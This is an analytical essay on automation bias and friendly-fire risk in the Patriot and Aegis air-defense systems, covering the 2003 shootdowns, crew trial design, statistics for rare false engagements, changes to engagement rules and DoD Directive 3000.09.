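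The result was automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. In a 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when people do nothing because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. They also say that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Requiring a person's approval therefore does not guarantee that a wrong engagement will be stopped either.

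*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses a stricter standard, "positive human control," which requires a person to decide whether to fire by thinking the problem through, not by simply accepting the system's recommendation. Testers can't observe thinking directly, but they can show crews the same recommendation with and without evidence against it. If crews authorize the shot equally often in both cases, their approval adds no protection.

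### The Build 6 test

The Army soon had a chance to check whether crews could do better, during the user test of a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6. It had written the new version partly to correct faults that had contributed to the 2003 losses. In the test, it also tried a larger team, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, at the battalion command post. If the idea worked, that team would take over firing decisions from the two operators in a battery's van.

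Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. According to Hawley, fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" during the test itself, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. He gives no count, so readers can't tell whether the new software had made such errors rarer.

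Poor training also made the results hard to interpret. If an unprepared crew fires at a friendly aircraft, testers can't tell how much of the fault lies with the software and how much with the training. Planners then rewrote parts of the test to suit what the crews could manage. Hawley calls this a "hollow test," a term from the Government Accountability Office, because the event takes place as required but testers learn little from it.

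Army evaluators concluded that operating Build 6 required more than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly omitted the crew problems. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned. By then, crews were learning to question the system's classifications, but their training was not much longer than before.

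### Recent experiments on automated advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

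The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which had run the same experiment on 9,000 people in nine countries. In the main comparison, the cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time and the comparison group 11.6 percent. The cadet study's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but a similar ratio. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they believed it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

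The researchers suggest that military education may help people trust advice appropriately. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. People who already know the answer have less reason to change it, so the cadets' skill may explain much of the difference. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

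The cadets followed the advice more often when the adviser sounded better tested, even though the advice was no more accurate. Crews in a trial should therefore hear the same claims about the software as crews in the field.

People are also less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction meant extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. In automatic mode, the air-defense system fires unless the crew makes the effort to veto the engagement.

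A display that shows the system's reasoning may help the crew stop a wrong engagement. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used automated advice more accurately, and made correct decisions faster, when they could see the reasoning behind it. Showing them the system's confidence had no net benefit. When confidence was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. An air-defense display could list the conditions or points that produced a hostile label, and testers could run the same scenarios with and without the list.

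Studies of volunteers may exaggerate automation bias in trained crews. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the outcome. However, the Patriot crews of 2003 were doing their own jobs, with lives at stake, and still accepted wrong labels.

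### Designing a crew trial

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator oversight and control after it reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that crews had used a largely automatic mode, suited to heavy missile attacks, in a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley and Mares quote the board's advice to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises." They add that replaying the surprises of 2003 isn't enough because the next ones may be different.

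Testers can use surprise events to train crews and to measure their performance. The following design is a proposal, not a documented Army or Navy procedure, and its numbers are invented.

The test uses twenty ordinary crews from several units, with those units' actual staff turnover and training gaps. A few more crews, trained to the full required standard, run the same scenarios so that testers can tell whether errors come from poor training or poor design. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* links the Red Sea loss to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Test conditions should also be realistic, because a hand-picked crew with perfect equipment would not show the effects of these problems.

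Each crew stands a four-hour watch at real consoles that receive simulated signals. Most tracks are ordinary traffic with correct labels. Ten real threats and two harmless flights that the system labels hostile appear at times the crew can't predict. The harmless flights might be an airliner in an emergency descent and a returning fighter with a dead transponder. Some of the attackers imitate harmless flights so that a crew can't do well by vetoing anything unusual.

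The false labels have to be rare. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a false label appeared every ten minutes, the crew would soon learn to distrust the system, and the test would overstate how reliably they can veto a wrong engagement.

Testers also vary how easily the crew can get the contrary evidence. In some runs it is on the operator's own screen, in others the crew can get it only by radio, and in others they can't get it at all. If crews fail only when they have no evidence, they need a better data link, and telling them to be more vigilant won't help. In some runs, testers have a second battery repeat the false label using the same bad data, as may have happened in the F/A-18 case, to see whether the crew treat the repetition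 as independent confirmation.

Across the 20 ordinary crews, this gives 40 false labels and 200 real threats:

| Measure | What testers record | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | False labels that someone questioned | 34 of 40 |
| Correct vetoes | Wrong engagements that the crew stopped before launch | 28 of 40 |
| Time to intervene | Time from the false label to the veto, and time left before launch | Median of 19 seconds, with 11 left |
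| Wrong vetoes | Real threats whose engagement the crew stopped | 10 of 200 |
| Missed threats | Real threats that got through for any reason, including hesitation | 14 of 200 |

These crews stopped 70 percent of the wrong engagements and 5 percent of the right ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. A crew could stop every wrong engagement by vetoing everything, or let every right one proceed by vetoing nothing, but its gap would be zero either way. Testers should examine the six cases in which someone questioned a false label but nobody stopped the engagement, since those crews noticed the problem but lacked the evidence or time to act.

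Testers should count a veto as a success only if the system would otherwise have fired, which they can check by replaying the same tracks without a crew. They can also pause some runs without warning and ask each operator which mode the system is in and what would make it fire. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case would apparently have answered wrongly.

### When a raid leaves no time to check

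A crew that checks every label may be too slow to survive a missile raid. Hawley criticizes automatic mode, but he accepts that a large raid could overwhelm operators and that trusting the system too little is also dangerous. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force took over Patriot's firing decisions, an arrangement he considered often too slow for ballistic missiles.

Suppose 12 tracks become eligible for engagement within a minute and the crew needs 15 seconds to check each one, so they can check only four. In automatic mode, the system engages the other eight unchecked. The crew would want this if all eight were missiles, but their veto wouldn't protect a misclassified fighter among them.

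One compromise is to use automatic mode only for ballistic missiles and have a person authorize every shot at an aircraft. This would protect an airliner only if the system correctly classified it as an aircraft. It wouldn't have saved White, because the batteries that fired at him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

The need for speed also doesn't justify leaving automatic mode on throughout a war. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles over 30 days in Iraq. It expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time, so testers can't assume that crews will always have as much time as they did in Iraq.

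Testers can repeat the crew trial with increasing numbers of tracks per minute to find when the crew's veto stops working. Suppose crews stop 70 percent of wrong engagements at one track a minute, 60 percent at three and 10 percent at 12. The crew is a useful safeguard on a quiet night, but during a raid the system would fire at 90 of every 100 harmless aircraft that it wrongly labeled hostile. Planners who relied on the quiet-night figure would expect it to fire at 30.

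## What a clean test record proves

If crews stop 70 percent of wrong engagements, the number of aircraft still in danger depends on how often the system labels harmless aircraft hostile. Testers can estimate that rate from their runs, but measuring a rare error takes a great many runs. The number of missions the coalition flew in the 2003 Iraq war gives an idea of how many, and it was far more than a test program could stage.

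### Three error rates from one war

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and some 60 Patriot fire units, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four other nations. Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

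According to Hawley, American units made 11 engagements in all. The other two destroyed the British Tornado and the Navy F/A-18. Those two errors look very different depending on what they are divided by:

| Two false engagements out of | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American units | 11 | 18 percent |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Sorties × fire units | About 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

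A commander can use the first rate to see how often a Patriot shot was wrong, and a pilot can use the second to see the average risk per flight. The third assumes that every battery could observe every sortie, which exaggerates the exposure because many flights would never have come near most of the batteries. The board said only that the possible observations were "in the millions."

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true average were two false engagements per war of this size, about one such war in seven would have none by chance.

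### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real threats and wrongly flags only one friendly sortie in 1,000. Those invented rates sound good, but with the numbers from 2003 they give:

true alarms = 9 × 0.99 ≈ 9

false alarms = 41,000 × 0.001 = 41

share of alarms that are right = 9 ÷ (9 + 41) ≈ 18 percent

(Hawley's 18 percent is the share of engagements that were wrong, so the match is a coincidence.) Friendly aircraft outnumber threats so heavily that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the threats together. Better detection barely helps, because catching all nine missiles would still leave 41 false alarms. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes much difference:

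| Friendly sorties wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 68 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96 percent |

In the invented trial, crews stopped 70 percent of wrong engagements and 5 percent of right ones. With those crews, the one-in-1,000 system would fire at about 12 friendly aircraft and eight missiles.

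The calculation assumes one decision per sortie, but the 1987 version of Patriot recalculated its labels every few seconds. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a formula for software that handles a stream of inputs, each with the same chance p of causing a failure:

chance of at least one failure in n inputs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

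If a flight stays in view for 10 minutes and the system updates its label every five seconds, n is 120. An error rate of one in a million per update then becomes about 120 in a million per flight, or about five false alarms in 41,000 sorties. The formula assumes that errors are independent from one update to the next, but one moment of a steep descent looks much like the next, so the errors would cluster on fewer flights. Testers should state whether a rate is per update, per flight or per hour.

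### The rule of three

Suppose testers run n independent flights and the system makes no false engagement. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. It is well known in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For small samples, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For Patriot's nine missiles, counting the probable success as a success, the miss rate could be as high as 28 percent. The war therefore didn't establish a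 detection rate close to the 99 percent in the example above.

This table shows what a clean record allows, assuming that each run takes one minute on a single simulator:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | False alarms this allows in 41,000 sorties | Time to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 410 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 2 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 3 weeks |
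| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | Nearly 6 years |

Three million runs are feasible against the written rule alone, but not on real equipment. Even if the system had correctly handled all 28 friendly presentations in the 1996 Patriot plan, its error rate could still have been as high as 10 percent. Engineers used the 279 scripted flights for ACAS X to find problems and to check the simulations, which could then supply the large number of runs. Katz and colleagues explain that the flights were never meant to demonstrate that ACAS X met its safety requirements.

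Greater confidence needs more runs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 clean runs, instead of 3,000. He also reports that a period without failure supports only an even chance that the system will run that long again without one. By that reasoning, a month of war without a false engagement would justify only even odds of another.

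A single failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so one false engagement in 3,000 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 630.

#### A bound is not a forecast

The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. It doesn't make 41 false alarms likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. For example, a planner who expected 41 false alarms might turn off an automatic mode that the base needed against missiles.

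Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with what people knew beforehand. The result depends on the starting assumption. If testers first treat every possible error rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean runs they should expect about 14 false alarms in 41,000 sorties. Another standard neutral assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about seven. Winkler and his co-authors recommend using real prior information instead, which in Patriot's case would have included the earlier tests in which it misclassified tracks.

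### When another run adds no evidence

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs may not be independent. As Littlewood explains, a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Similarly, a fixed rule that passes one emergency descent will pass an exact copy of it 3,000 times. Those 3,000 runs count as one trial, which leaves an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate.

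Butler and Finelli make the same point with a different argument. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so its errors look random only because its inputs from the outside world vary. For engagement rules, those inputs are flights, so what a clean test record proves depends on how many different flights the testers have sampled.

Near-copies of a test can add little evidence. Suppose testers take 10 descent profiles and fly each in 300 slightly different winds. If the result depends almost entirely on the profile, they have about 10 trials, not 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

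Repeating a flight is more useful on real equipment. Littlewood notes that some software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what else the computer is doing. Running the same flight again could expose such a fault, and a second crew might react differently from the first. The extra runs provide evidence about the equipment or the crews, but they still cover only one flight.

### Why difficult cases don't give a rate

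Even 3,000 truly different test flights support an estimate of the failure rate only if they resemble real traffic. Littlewood describes this problem with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The testing was intensive, but the test cases didn't represent the demands the reactor would make, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. Experts considered all the evidence and agreed that it supported a rate of only one failure in 1,000 demands. That was enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

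Searching for failures makes the mismatch much larger. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while errors in the sensor data misplaced it. The researchers chose those errors in three ways:

| How they chose the sensor errors | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
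|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 percent |
| A model trained to generate varied failures | 300 | 3.1 percent |

The software was the same each time, so the differences come from how the researchers chose the runs. The two searches prove that collisions can happen and help engineers find out why. They don't show that the truck crashes in 95 percent or 3 percent of cut-ins.

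The random runs support an upper bound on the collision rate of about one in 670 runs. Such runs can also be used to tell good software from bad, since a simpler driving program crashed in 40 percent of its random runs. But the bound applies only to one kind of maneuver, with sensor errors as large as the specification allows. Warner and colleagues didn't measure the errors of a real sensor, so the bound isn't a crash rate for real roads.

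If a search finds 40 harmless flights that an air-defense system would engage, testers should report 40 ways the system can fail. A failure rate, calculated by dividing 40 by the number of runs, would mostly measure how good the search was at finding such flights.

### Weighting flights by how common they are

Testers can still estimate a rate from mostly dangerous flights by using importance sampling, which corrects for the bias by giving each result a weight:

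weight = share of real traffic ÷ share of test runs

Suppose one flight in 10,000 makes an emergency descent, but testers use emergency descents for 500 of their 1,000 runs. The system wrongly engages 100 of them and none of the 500 ordinary flights. The raw failure rate is 10 percent. Each emergency descent has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated real rate is:

100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002

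That is two in 100,000, or fewer than one false engagement in 41,000 flights.

The estimate is fragile, though, because each ordinary flight has a weight of about two. If the system had wrongly engaged one of them, the estimate would have been 100 times higher, at about 83 false engagements. So testers can't neglect the ordinary flights. They could run many more of them, or use a solver to prove that the written rule never allows the system to engage them and then check that the software follows the rule.

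*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) states that for importance sampling to be unbiased, every case that can occur in reality must have some chance of appearing in the test. If testers never include a returning fighter with a dead transponder, no weighting can add the rules' failures in that case to the estimate.

#### Where the real frequencies come from

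The weights also require a record of real traffic, and records made for another purpose may leave out the flights that matter here. Kochenderfer (2008) describes a model of close encounters between aircraft, based on American radar data. The model was built to test collision warnings, so it excludes 125,003 encounters between aircraft flying in formation and 51,984 in special-use airspace, which is often military. It also excludes altitude readings that implied a climb or descent of more than 5,000 feet a minute.

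Those were reasonable choices for collision warnings. But the Boeing 737 over the Alps initially descended at more than 6,000 feet a minute, which this model can't generate. The modelers added one to every count in their tables so that combinations they never observed would still have a small chance of appearing, but this helps only with values inside the model's limits.

If testers don't know how often each type of flight really occurs, they can report a separate rate for each type, and others can weight those rates by the traffic they expect. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), which tests how a drone avoids other aircraft, reports its results by aircraft type because those figures also apply to airspace with a different mix of traffic.

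Suppose the system engages 20 percent of emergency descents and 30 percent of returning fighters with dead transponders. In peacetime, with one emergency descent in 10,000 flights and no such fighters, it would make about 0.8 false engagements in 41,000 flights. In a war where one flight in 200 is a fighter returning with a dead transponder, those fighters alone would add about 62 false engagements over the same number of flights.

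The drawback of separate rates is that each rests on fewer runs. Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for subgroups such as age groups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that it can make a side effect nobody observed in the trials look more common than it is. An aircraft type with 30 clean runs gets a bound of 10 percent, mainly because it had so few runs.

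*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining the bounds makes them even more pessimistic. Suppose 10 equally common types each have 300 clean runs. Each type's bound is 1 percent, so the average is also 1 percent. But together the testers have 3,000 clean runs, spread across the types in proportion to how common they are, and these support an overall bound of 0.1 percent. The testers should therefore calculate the overall bound from the pooled runs.

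### Coverage claims and rate claims

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes between finding individual failures, proving a system correct, and estimating how probable failure is. For engagement rules, the first two support claims about coverage, meaning which flights and settings the testers examined and what they found. Only the third supports a claim about a rate. Testers can overstate either kind:

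| Evidence | Overstated claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| A solver finds no ordinary descent that meets the rule | The system will never engage an airliner on an ordinary descent | The written rule excludes every flight descending at 2,000 feet a minute or less, if the altitude data are right |
| A covering array produces no false engagement | The system is safe under all conditions | No false engagement occurred with any three of these eight factors in any combination of the listed values |
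| A search finds 40 false engagements in 300 runs | The system fails 13 percent of the time | At least these 40 flights can cause a false engagement |
| 3,000 random flights produce no false engagement | The system doesn't make false engagements | The 95 percent upper bound is one per 1,000 flights, for traffic like the sample |

Coverage is the share of possible combinations that were tested, not the chance that the next flight will be safe. With eight factors of four values each, a covering array of 200 tests could include 100 percent of the three-way combinations but only 0.3 percent of the complete eight-factor combinations. A coverage claim should come with a list of the factors and values tested and any important ones the testers left out, such as IFF faults.

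A claimed failure rate should be reported with the number of independent flights, how testers chose them, and the number of failures. The report should also state the software version, the engagement mode, whether a crew could intervene, and the weapons control status, because a rate measured under "weapons tight" doesn't apply under "weapons free".

A system can have a low overall rate of wrongful engagements and still fail every time in one kind of emergency. Suppose it would fire at every airliner in an emergency descent, and one flight in 10,000 makes such a descent. A random sample of 3,000 flights has a 74 percent chance of containing none, so the testers would probably see a clean record. Their bound of one in 1,000 would be correct, since the true rate is one in 10,000. A coverage test that included a single emergency descent would expose the fault.

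## Changing the rules, testing again and approving them for use

The example rule would fire at an airliner in an emergency descent, so it has to change. But almost any change that protects harmless aircraft also helps attackers, who can fly the same way. Testers therefore need to run each proposed change against the harmless flights on their list and against a set of realistic attacks, and report both results.

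### Repairs and what they cost

The RAF Board wanted Patriot's missile criteria to reflect the weapons that Iraq had. To apply that advice to the example rule, suppose intelligence officers report that every missile within range of the site flies faster than 900 knots. Staff could then raise the speed threshold from 350 knots to 700, which would exclude airliners in emergency descents and fighters returning at normal speeds. But the higher threshold would also exclude enemy strike aircraft, drones and any slower missile that the officers didn't know about. Staff could partly cover these threats by keeping the 350-knot rule in semi-automatic mode, so that the crew still get a recommendation to fire at slower tracks.

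Wider corridors would protect airliners that stray a little, but they cover much more of the area around the site. A corridor 10 miles wide that passes 20 miles from the site covers about 14 percent of the area within 40 miles. Adding 10 miles on each side raises that to 39 percent, and an attacker anywhere in the corridor is safe from automatic fire. Even the wider corridor might not be wide enough. An airliner flying at 400 knots that turns 45 degrees off the center line, toward the site, leaves the corridor after a little over three minutes, when it is seven miles from the site and still descending.

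A second source of identification, such as the position reports military aircraft send over a data link, would help identify a fighter whose transponder has failed. Suppose the transponder fails on one returning flight in 50 and the position reports are missing on one in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen on only one flight in 1,000. But if a single power failure can disable both, they could fail together on close to one flight in 50. The Gettysburg had faults in both its IFF and its data link on the same night. Airliners carry neither IFF nor the military data link, so they need a different second source, such as a telephone line to air traffic control. Every extra check also takes time, and staff have to decide what the system does when the second source is unavailable.

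Staff can also limit where and when automatic mode may operate. For example, they could allow it only against tracks that the radar first detects above 60,000 feet, where airliners don't fly. That limit depends on measured altitude rather than on the system's classification, so it would have excluded the Tornado, which was at about 18,000 feet, even though Patriot classified it as a missile. It might not have saved the Navy F/A-18 if Patriot was reacting to a false track. However, a person would have to authorize every shot at a low-flying missile, and those missiles often leave the least time to respond.

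Limiting the hours of automatic mode is simpler. If crews use it only during raids, for two hours a day, and traffic is spread evenly over the day, 92 percent of harmless flights never encounter it. But friendly fighters are often in the air during a raid, and the first missile of a surprise attack would arrive while the system was still in semi-automatic mode.

### Why one pause can't suit every target

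Suppose staff replace the example rule's 30-second review time with a 60-second pause, after which the system checks the conditions again and fires if they still hold. To keep the arithmetic simple, the pause starts when a track comes within 40 nautical miles:

airliner: 400 knots × 60 seconds ≈ 7 nautical miles, leaving 33

missile: 1,800 knots × 60 seconds = 30 nautical miles, leaving 10

When the pause ends, the airliner is still about five minutes from the site, but the missile is 20 seconds from impact. The site has to launch an interceptor immediately and has almost no chance of a second shot if the first one misses. In practice, only 10 seconds would remain, because the example rule also requires the conditions to hold for 10 seconds before the pause can start, and the missile covers another five miles in that time.

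A sixty-second pause is too long if the target is a missile, and the delay alone doesn't protect an airliner in an emergency descent. The descent lasts four minutes or more, so the airliner still meets all six conditions when the pause ends, and the system fires. The pause protects the airliner only if someone uses it to call the pilot or air traffic control.

A better rule would set the pause by the time available:

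longest pause = distance ÷ speed − time reserved for the interception

With 60 seconds reserved, the results are very different for different tracks:

| Track | Distance when the pause starts | Time to reach the site | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner at 400 knots | 40 miles | 360 seconds | 300 seconds |
| The same airliner, starting its descent later | 20 miles | 180 seconds | 120 seconds |
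| Low-flying cruise missile at 450 knots | 15 miles | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Missile at 1,800 knots | 40 miles | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |

A 300-second pause is longer than many emergency descents, but shorter than the seven-minute descent that Euronews described. An airliner that begins descending 20 miles away is still in danger.

The formula also assumes that an attacker has to reach the site to harm it. Suppose enemy aircraft carry missiles with a range of 20 miles. An aircraft at 400 knots flies from 40 miles away to 20 miles away in 180 seconds, so with the same reserve the pause can't exceed 120 seconds. Staff who want a longer pause would have to accept that a real attacker may fire first.

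The system should calculate the pause from measured speed and distance, not from the classification. If every track classified as a missile got the short pause, a misclassified fighter would get it too. A false track that appears to move like a missile would still get the short pause, even when the system uses measured speed.

### What happened after Patriot's test warnings

Developers never fully fixed the misclassification that Patriot's tests had revealed before 2003, and Hawley blames this partly on the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991. Units using Patriot accepted the developers' lack of urgency and still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Developers meanwhile looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence and ways to recognize an aircraft that doesn't reply to IFF. The Army's inquiry after the losses concluded that Patriot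 was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

The Army's way of classifying test results was another reason such findings didn't lead to repairs. It treated soldiers' performance as a question of support, not of how well the system worked, so a crew that fired at the wrong aircraft didn't necessarily count against Patriot. A finding is more likely to lead to a repair if the test report names the person who must make it, the deadline, and the test that will show whether it worked. Until the repair passes that test, crews need to know about the fault.

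Changes meant to make the system safer can also be dangerous. Keeping launchers in standby was a precaution after the Tornado loss, but nobody seems to have tested the precaution in automatic mode with a false track on the screen before it contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

Changing a threshold may not fix some faults. Hawley compares Patriot with an air traffic control system that the FAA abandoned in the 1990s after spending more than $3.5 billion. Controllers were reluctant to accept it, and tests suggested that it might not be reliable enough. He thinks Patriot's developers had likewise committed to a concept whose errors could be difficult and expensive to correct.

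#### Taking away the authority to fire

After the F/A-18 loss, Patriot units lost the authority to fire on their own, and the Air Force took over the decision.

There was a good case for the restriction. The air headquarters knew which missions were returning and when, but a battery might not. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so a mistaken shot was a constant risk, while missile attacks came only every few days. The restriction also took effect immediately, whereas new software and better training would take years.

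The main objection to requiring batteries to request permission to fire is the delay. If a request takes 30 seconds, a missile at 1,800 knots covers 15 nautical miles in that time. The request also needs a working link, and the battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only through a neighboring unit's radio relay. A higher headquarters may also miss the mistake. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 loss, the command center accepted the batteries' false reports and ordered the launch.

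The restriction looks sensible for aircraft, which usually leave minutes to decide, but for ballistic missiles it could lead to the loss of the base that Patriot is there to defend. One compromise would return the authority to the battery when the time to last launch falls below, say, 45 seconds. But in both 2003 losses the crews believed they were facing a missile, so the compromise could have given them back the authority in the same cases that led to the restriction.

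### Running the old tests again

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change, to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work. Testers keep a library of flights with the correct result for each, run the whole library on the old and new versions of the rules, and look into every difference. Whenever they find a new failure, they add the flight that revealed it to the library.

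Small changes can have surprising effects. Because of the 100-foot steps in the altitude data, the computer can calculate only certain rates of descent for the example rule, such as 2,400, 3,600 or 4,800 feet a minute. Suppose staff raise the threshold in the fifth condition to spare airliners:

| Written threshold (feet a minute) | Steady descents that meet the condition for 10 seconds |
|---|---|
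| More than 3,000 | Above 3,200 |
| More than 3,500 | Above 3,200 |
| More than 3,600 | Above 4,400 |

Raising the threshold by 500 feet a minute changes nothing, because a calculated rate of 3,600 still exceeds it. Raising it by another 100 feet a minute increases the effective limit by 1,200. An airliner descending steadily at 4,000 feet a minute is then safe, and testers who reran only that flight would call the change a success. They would also need to rerun the attacks to discover that an attacker diving at 4,300 feet a minute now escapes too, if the system measures its height in the same steps.

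A full rerun doesn't have to take long. For a system like Patriot, testers could run each of the 16 harmless flights in the earlier list in two engagement modes, under three weapons control statuses, and with a transponder that works, fails or gives the wrong code. That makes 288 runs, which would take less than five hours at a minute each, not counting the attack runs. Tests with crews and live aircraft are much slower, so testers have to decide which ones each change requires. For instance, a new display has to be tested with crews, and a new IFF unit with real transponders. The clean runs used to establish a statistical bound for the old version don't automatically count toward the new one.

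### Rules that crews edit in the field

Regression testing works best when a central team makes every change and can test it before release. But Aegis crews can write and activate doctrine statements at sea. The Navy's acceptance tests of the software, however thorough, can't have included statements that crews wrote afterward.

Testers can cover some of this in advance. If a crew can switch 20 existing statements on or off, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets, which a computer can check against the harmless flights. They should test the statements together because an identification statement doesn't fire at anything itself, but loosening it could label more tracks "hostile" and cause an unchanged Auto-Special statement to engage them.

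New statements are harder. The following safeguards are proposals, since public sources don't show how the Navy checks its crews' edits:

- Engineers test a permitted range for each setting, and the software refuses values outside it.
- Before a new statement takes effect, a computer on the ship runs it, together with all the active ones, against the library of harmless flights and attacks.
- Until it passes, the system can only recommend shots under that statement, and a person has to authorize each one.
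- Each statement expires after a set time or when the ship leaves the area, so that the next watch doesn't inherit a rule written for somewhere else.

Retesting makes it harder for crews to change the rules quickly. They can edit the rules because an enemy may use a missile that nobody ashore expected, and a ship under attack can't wait for a laboratory to test the change. A check on board that takes a few minutes seems reasonable before a quiet transit. During a raid it may take too long, so the captain would need a way to skip it, and the ship's log should record each time that happens.

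### What Directive 3000.09 requires

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action, even if an operator can override it. Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special doctrine appear to fit that definition. A system that also has a semi-automatic mode still counts as autonomous.

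#### Testing and retesting

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Developers must do rigorous verification and validation, and test the weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Under the directive, this doesn't mean eliminating the risk by never firing, but the directive gives no number for an acceptable level.

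After the first operational tests, any change to the system must undergo appropriate testing to ensure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new operating states (combinations of settings and conditions). DOT&E can order extra tests of each new state. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need a new operational test. The standby order in the F/A-18 case shows the value of that provision, because the danger lay in the move from "standby" to "ready".

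The services must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing, even if the software stays the same. A new airline route past a battery could be such a change.

The directive is less clear about rules that crews edit. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and certification, which suggests that a crew shouldn't activate a statement outside the tested range. On a literal reading, every new statement could also create a new operating state. But the directive doesn't mention such edits, and DOT&E could hardly order a test for each one.

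#### Which systems escape senior review

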